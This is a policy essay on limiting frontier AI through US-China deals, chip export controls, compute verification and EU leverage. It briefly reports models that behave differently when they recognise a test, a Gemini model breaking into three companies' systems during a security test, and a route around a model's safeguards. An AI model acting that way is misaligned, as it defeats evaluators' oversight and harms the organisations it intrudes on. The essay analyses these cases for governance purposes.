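The chips on offer seem to be worth less to Beijing than Americans expect. Nvidia's H200 is about 30% more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei does not expect to match it until late 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment. US rules from January 2026 would allow Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, perhaps two million. Yet by May nobody had completed a sale, and the US commerce secretary blamed Chinese policy, The Washington Times reported. A commentary from Fudan University blames American licence conditions and security reviews, which have increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Both explanations are plausible. China would also have little reason to build an industry on American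 chips if it expected the next US president to cut off the supply.

The concession that would tempt China most, the means to make its own chips, would also be the worst for enforcing a deal. China has reportedly asked Washington to lift controls on the advanced memory that AI chips need, according to Transformer. It would also gain from the chipmaking machines that the Netherlands does not let it buy. If China broke an agreement, the United States could stop selling it finished chips, but it could not take back a working factory. Negotiators could partly solve this problem by supplying chips in instalments, each after a successful inspection.

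The United States could instead use threats to get a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to throttle China through trade to get a deal that binds both countries. In the model, the threat makes racing worth less to China instead of making the halt worth more. But China can retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that China can restrict rare earths, the metals used in missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

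ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who expect Beijing to use safety talks as a cover for complaining about export controls. Beijing probably will complain, but that does not make the talks pointless, because a government that says what it wants in return is at least bargaining.

### Does China break its agreements?

The same critics say that Beijing has a long history of deception, including in arms control. Its record is more mixed than that.

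China joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, in 1991, and officially ended production of the gas CFC-11 before the 2010 deadline. A few years later, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded rising emissions. In 2019 scientists traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently kept using the gas to make insulating foam. The government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and emissions soon fell to roughly their earlier level. As far as anyone can tell, the government had signed in good faith, but it did not control its own companies until foreigners detected the cheating.

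China has admitted international inspectors hundreds of times since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, mainly to sites it has declared. The treaty also lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has. China has a special interest in the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China. The US State Department still says it cannot certify that China complies fully, partly because of research on toxins with possible military uses.

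China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996. It signed the treaty banning such tests that September but, like the United States, has never ratified it. American officials suspect China of very small secret tests, which it denies. A worldwide network of sensors would almost certainly have detected a large test, so China has at least kept the part of its promise that others can check.

China, which joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, has been slow to obey some of the organization's rulings. It dropped its export quotas on rare earths within months of losing a case over them in 2014, but after losing a case over electronic payments in 2012, it took until 2020 to let the first American card network start processing payments in its currency. Trading partners also complain of subsidies and pressure to hand over technology, which are harder to prove.

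The worst precedent for a treaty is the South China Sea dispute. In July 2016 a tribunal under the UN's law of the sea convention found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of those waters. China had ratified the convention, but it refused to take part in the case and declared the award null and void. Great powers often reject such rulings, as the United States did when it ignored the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling for Nicaragua. Still, if Beijing treats AI as a core part of sovereignty, as Su says, it will not let a foreign panel decide whether a Chinese laboratory must stop its work.

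China has also restricted a technology without a treaty. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and since March 2021 it has been a crime to implant an edited human embryo. The state acted quickly once the scandal had embarrassed it, but laboratories may still edit embryos for research. As with autonomous weapons, the limit covers use but not development. It was also easy for China to accept because edited babies promised no military or economic advantage.

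The six cases suggest that China keeps agreements better when outsiders can measure what it does, and that it rejects outside judges when it considers its sovereignty at stake. They are too few to show how likely it is to keep an AI treaty. A cap on training compute would be most like the Montreal Protocol, because companies might well be the first to cheat. But cheating would be harder to detect than under the Protocol, because a training run releases no gas that sensors in Japan could pick up.

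### What could inspectors check in China?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News in September that America could neither trust China on AI nor verify what it does, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Dong, by contrast, argues that verification has to come before trust, as it did in the Cold War. Dong wants outsiders to run repeatable tests and systems to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

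Chinese scholars have also studied verification in detail. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three approaches, based on oversight, mathematical proof and the computing infrastructure itself. The researchers warn that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements still need research and testing.

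The Chinese government is more guarded than Chinese scholars. In the nuclear test ban negotiations, it wanted inspections to be hard to start, and under the final text at least 30 members of a 51-member council must approve one. China would probably ask for a similar hurdle in an AI treaty. If the vote took weeks, the computers could be switched to harmless work before inspectors arrived.

Counting chips is the simplest check, but a rough calculation shows its limits. If China had a million chips like the H200 and inspectors found 95% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, in about 58 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take them more than a year and a half. These figures assume that each chip performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second during training. A chip count would therefore work much better for verifying a high cap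 than a low one. It would also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad unless the host countries took part.

Inspectors would have to go further to find out what the chips are doing. War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could require data centre operators to hand over logs of how they used the machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special hardware in data centres to record their activity, and using one data centre that both sides have checked to test those records without revealing the models to either side. With both in place, a company would find it hard to disguise a forbidden training run as ordinary customer traffic.

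The fear of backdoors in the Fudan commentary applies to this hardware as much as to Nvidia's chips. Neither government is likely to install the other's monitoring device in its best data centres, so the two countries would have to design one together, which could take years. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. The design work should begin before there is a treaty, because negotiators can only use methods that exist. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because checking them required intrusive inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on.

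Even then, some things would remain hard to check. Dong notes that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a single certificate would prove little and checks would have to continue.

### The problem of open weights

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) called the largest open-source model ever released. Moonshot said the model performed nearly as well as one of Anthropic's best models at a fraction of the cost.

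Chinese companies publish their models for good commercial reasons. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that openness and low prices spread Chinese AI abroad and help Chinese laboratories improve their models faster. Customers in China pay little for text services, according to the Asia Society, so a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. The Brussels Times reports that the American share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year.

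A treaty that banned the publication of very capable models would hurt Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish their models, far more than OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to models on their own servers. Beijing would see it as one more attempt at containment. But a treaty that allowed publication would leave a loophole, because people could keep training their copies of a published model during a halt. The parties would at least have to agree on tests to run before a model is published. Beijing would probably need a new rule for this, since its filing procedure was written for services.

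Releasing models openly does help inspectors, because an American or European laboratory can download a Chinese model and test it without a visa or anyone's permission. But the laboratory learns nothing about the stronger models that its developer keeps for itself.

Beijing may be reconsidering openness for its own reasons. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that in July it was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, and describes both the US and Chinese governments as tightening control over frontier AI. Such controls would give China the legal means to stop the release of a dangerous model, and would make a ban on publication easier for it to accept. They would also leave foreign testers with fewer Chinese models to examine, so a treaty would depend even more on inspectors, whom China has not yet agreed to admit.

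## What could the EU contribute to a limit, and what holds it back?

The EU has very little frontier development to stop. The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, a commentary from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations. The EU shares the rest with Britain, Japan, India and other countries, so its own share is probably well below 10%. In 2024 the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from the rest of the world.

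By a stricter standard, the EU's share of frontier models is zero. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, as a Californian law does. As of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered in the EU had trained a model with that much compute. Outside estimates put Mistral's models below the threshold.

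A European promise to halt frontier training would therefore stop almost nothing today. The EU can instead offer influence over companies and governments elsewhere.

### Conditions on access to the market

A company that wants European customers must comply with the AI Act, and few other governments require anything similar. Schwab and colleagues compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that none of the 19 legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions they found across all 20 jurisdictions are in binding law.

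EU officials would like companies to apply European rules worldwide, as many did with the EU's data protection law. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, and Schwab and colleagues summarise two views on whether it will happen with AI. Christoph doubts it will, because an AI company can sell one model everywhere and write the detailed risk reports only for Europe. Data protection law, by contrast, forced companies to rebuild the systems that handled personal data, and running a second, weaker system for other countries made no sense. Iradukunda answers that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, which is too expensive to customise for each market.

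Both are right, but about different duties. Suppose tests show that a model can help someone design a dangerous virus. If the company retrains the model to remove that ability, customers in Brazil get the safer version too. If it instead adds a filter to block dangerous questions, it can switch the filter off outside Europe. The EU would therefore affect the rest of the world most through duties to change the model itself or protect it from theft.

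Market access gives the EU much less influence over open-weight models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that when Italy banned the DeepSeek app, the model's parameters remained free to download, including from Hugging Face. A ban on such a model would have to track copies of its files across many countries.

The EU could also remove an obstacle to pacing by clarifying which agreements between AI companies its competition law allows. Amodei wants the US to waive its competition rules for pacing, but an American waiver would not protect companies from Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, which bans agreements that restrict competition. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the competition lawyer Stijn Huijts thinks a pacing agreement could be illegal if it held back innovation or disadvantaged new entrants, while carefully structured talks on safety standards may be allowed. The Commission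 could publish guidance without waiting for an international treaty.

### ASML and who controls its exports

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chinese engineers have used these to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times. This method costs more than using EUV and yields fewer working chips.

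The Dutch government, not the European Commission, formally decides where ASML may sell, although the United States has often determined the result. EU law provides a common list of sensitive goods and a common procedure, but national governments grant the licences and can also control goods that are not on the list.

| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The first sale of an EUV machine to China was stopped | The Netherlands, under heavy American pressure |
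| 2023 | The more advanced DUV machines began to need a licence | The Netherlands |
| October 2023 | Two older DUV models came under restrictions because they contain American parts | The United States alone |
| September 2024 | Licensing of those two models moved to The Hague | The Netherlands, using American wording |
| April 2026 | A bill, the MATCH Act, gave allies 150 days to match American restrictions | Members of the US Congress from both parties |
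| November 2026 | The government called the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable | The Netherlands |

The first and fifth rows come from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and the last comes from IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The other rows come from *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, published by the Croatian news site tportal. If the MATCH Act passed and the Dutch refused to comply, the US Commerce Department could claim authority over any foreign machine that contains American technology. This includes ASML's EUV machines, whose light source comes from San Diego.

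The Netherlands has already used its strongest leverage over China, because ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there. The Dutch government could still stop ASML from servicing the more than 300 DUV machines in Chinese factories. Without this maintenance, the factories' output of working chips would decline within 12 to 18 months. A ban would also be expensive for the Dutch. China provided 33% of ASML's 2025 revenue of 32.7 billion euros, and the company's finance chief says a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14 to 15%. Beijing might restrict raw material exports in return, and Chinese engineers might learn to copy the machines.

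Servicing may be more useful to a treaty as a reward. A factory that needs ASML's engineers to maintain its machines depends on ASML for as long as it runs. Negotiators could promise maintenance, or even newer machines, as long as inspectors found that China was complying.

The Dutch can use ASML to help restrain China if Washington agrees, but they can do very little to restrain American companies. In theory they could stop ASML from supplying the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips. But Washington could then block the American parts that ASML needs, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence.

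ASML could help both sides with verification, though. The company knows where it has installed its machines, so inspectors could use its records to identify the factories that can make advanced chips. They could then count chips as they leave the factory, which is easier than searching for them in data centres later.

### Evaluators

The Commission has legal powers over frontier models but few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

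Britain, by contrast, has experienced testers at its AI Security Institute, but companies work with it voluntarily. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing, the first time this had happened with a major model. The partnership von der Leyen has promised could combine British expertise with the EU's legal power to demand access, which would make the EU a credible host for common testing. Chinese officials would be more likely to trust the testing if they could appoint some of the testers.

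### Gathering other states

Hindustan Times reported that the Finnish-Norwegian call of September drew support from governments far from Europe, including those of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October. The EU can claim only part of the credit because Norway is not a member.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU has supported from the start, has attracted a narrower group than the September call. The Berlin think tank GPPi (2026) describes the convention as a test of whether European values-based regulation can have influence beyond the single market. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate the text. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members. None were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental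 East Asia. The September call asked for less and had no European legal model attached, which probably helped it attract a broader group.

Britain did not sign the September call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, pledged in a speech to the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Since Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year, it may be better placed than the EU to bring China into talks.

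### Dependence on American models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale worldwide for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, so Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the move disproportionate, and describes the order as a reversal of American policy.

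The interruption was short, but it showed European customers that their access depends on decisions in Washington. Two days later, an industry group demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) stated that "Europe relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine."

The order also showed how quickly a government can stop a frontier model if it controls the developer. The Commission's procedures are much slower, and it might hesitate to order a withdrawal because European companies and public authorities would lose a tool that their American competitors could keep using.

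The US government could also respond to European limits on AI with tariffs on unrelated industries, such as German carmaking. When several European countries introduced taxes on digital services, Washington threatened tariffs against those that would not withdraw them. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, treats this as a precedent for how the leading AI powers could block other countries' rules. The paper argues that a coalition is much harder to intimidate than a single country, and notes that the EU adopted the AI Act despite American opposition.

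Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", as Uuk notes, but so far American pressure has not made the Commission abandon its rules for frontier AI.

### Does building capacity conflict with seeking limits?

After the Dublin summit in November, von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for developing and running AI models, and mobilising around 30 billion euros for them. She said Europe needs to invest at least 500 billion euros to achieve technological sovereignty and promised a proposal for financing it, The Brussels Times reported. The EU's next long-term budget is still in dispute, and governments that want to spend less overall will not easily accept a large new fund, while member states are also divided on rules.

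Those who want the EU to build more AI capacity argue that nobody will listen to a region that cannot build or test advanced AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers, the influential countries other than the United States and China, are unlikely to match those two but still need enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination. ECFR wants the EU to found a club of middle powers that would share the cost of developing frontier AI.

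The opposing argument is that each new competitor makes a limit harder to agree on and enforce. Inspectors have more laboratories to check, and another government has a company to protect, as France and Germany did in the 2023 dispute over the AI Act. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts AI research and tries to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside it. If there were a third frontier power, it would have to be persuaded to join too.

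A rough calculation shows when the two aims conflict. The Commission has described a gigafactory as holding about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, as in the previous section's example, one gigafactory could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take one gigafactory more than nine months, but all seven together could complete it in about 41 days.

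| Worldwide cap on a single training run | What it would mean for the gigafactories |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Each could reach the cap in about three days, and would mostly run existing models |
| 10^26 FLOP | Each could reach the cap in a month, so European developers could catch up in size |
| 10^27 FLOP | One could reach it in nine months, but American companies with more chips would get there much sooner |

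A cap at 10^26 FLOP could suit Europe, since it would take away much of the American advantage in computing power. A pause would be worse, because it would lock in the present order, with Europe behind the frontier. During a pause, the gigafactories would still be useful for hospitals, factories and safety research. But a European company that had raised billions to build a frontier model would lose its reason to exist, so it would lobby against a pause.

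The EU can build data centres and seek limits at the same time, but it would be unwise to build a frontier developer first and ask for limits afterwards. A country can also have a say in negotiations without a frontier developer. The Netherlands, for example, matters to any agreement on chips, though it has not trained a frontier model. The EU could gain influence over a treaty by offering its AI gigafactories as the first sites for monitoring hardware. American and Chinese engineers could test the hardware there before either country had to let the other's equipment into its own data centres.

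### A coalition without the United States or China

*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that middle powers use access to their combined market to set limits without waiting for the United States and China. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit only models that had passed agreed pre-release tests and independent audits, so companies that didn't comply would lose customers. These countries would also pool their evaluators, share incident reports and agree on red lines in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The plan would extend what the AI Act already does to more countries and make it more costly for a company to leave Europe out.

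A much more drastic plan aims to prevent superintelligence altogether. It would work as follows:

1. The treaty takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population.
2. Members stop exporting AI chips and related software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
3. If a country outside the agreement pursues more dangerous research, all members respond together, first with targeted sanctions, then with broad embargoes and finally with complete economic isolation.
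4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The planners hope that Washington and Beijing would each fear that the other might join first. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have nearly 30% of world output but only about 9% of the world's population. They would need India, which would raise their share of the population to about 27%, or several other populous countries. India could therefore demand major concessions for joining.

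MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers control some of these. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, most advanced chips from Taiwan and much of the memory from South Korea. But the leading chip designers and cloud companies are American, and all three suppliers depend on American military protection. A coalition of middle powers would have to ask the governments most vulnerable to American pressure to take the greatest risk.

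The United States could put pressure on members of the group separately, offering one lower tariffs and threatening another, until someone gave in. Proponents of the drastic plan have conceded that their first version did not deal with this, and they suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave. Members would also have to give up the best AI services immediately, for a benefit that might come years later. An attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could cause the catastrophe that the treaty was meant to prevent, so nobody is likely to believe a threat to carry one out in self-defence.

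Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, objects even to the milder version. He thinks that enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile, that no international text can bind the US government, and that the EU could regulate foreign technology more easily when few people were paying attention. He thinks these states should instead regulate how people use AI. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an adviser at a meeting of experts in Ottawa in June said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause. Unlike Leicht, the adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

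The main rival idea is a US-led coalition. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Amodei and Hassabis proposed one to Trump and other leaders at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June, but that nothing binding came of it. Such a coalition would include the companies that matter most, but it would also confirm China's suspicion that the rules are meant to keep it behind.

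LaForge and Orr's plan is more realistic for middle powers because they could bear the burdens it would place on them. It might get American and Chinese companies to test their models more thoroughly before selling them, but it would not stop a company from training a more capable model at home. Preventing that would require much harsher sanctions, as the plan for the stronger coalition states.

### Could the EU enforce existing law instead?

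AlgorithmWatch objected to the September call because a treaty takes years, while existing law could be enforced now. The same objection applies to all these plans. According to cash.ch, the group's head, Matthias Spielkamp, wants the authorities to use the laws against hacking as well as the AI Act, and to hold developers liable. A year earlier, the group's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) took long-term risks seriously but argued that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken the governance of AI.

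The summer's events support his complaint about delay. According to Soares, Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, after OpenAI and Anthropic had described similar cases. Prosecutors and regulators can ask who was responsible without a new treaty.

The main reply is that the AI Act regulates products on the European market, so it may not cover an accident inside a laboratory. Huijts sees a similar gap in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers a large platform's own service but not a separate model that the company uses internally. Strict enforcement would therefore make products safer but leave the most dangerous stage of development mostly unaffected.

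Hacking laws avoid this gap because they protect the victim's computers wherever the attacking model came from, but they may not cover an attack that nobody intended. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who break in intentionally, and no person is known to have ordered the attack in the Hugging Face case. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company meant it to happen, or use a national law that also punishes recklessness. Civil claims for damages would be easier to win, but the damage was small.

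The EU could close part of the gap by amending the AI Act to cover the internal use of very capable models by any company that sells AI in Europe. The Act's last amendment took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to publication, far less time than a treaty would take. American companies would object strongly, and the Commission would need many more than 36 evaluators.
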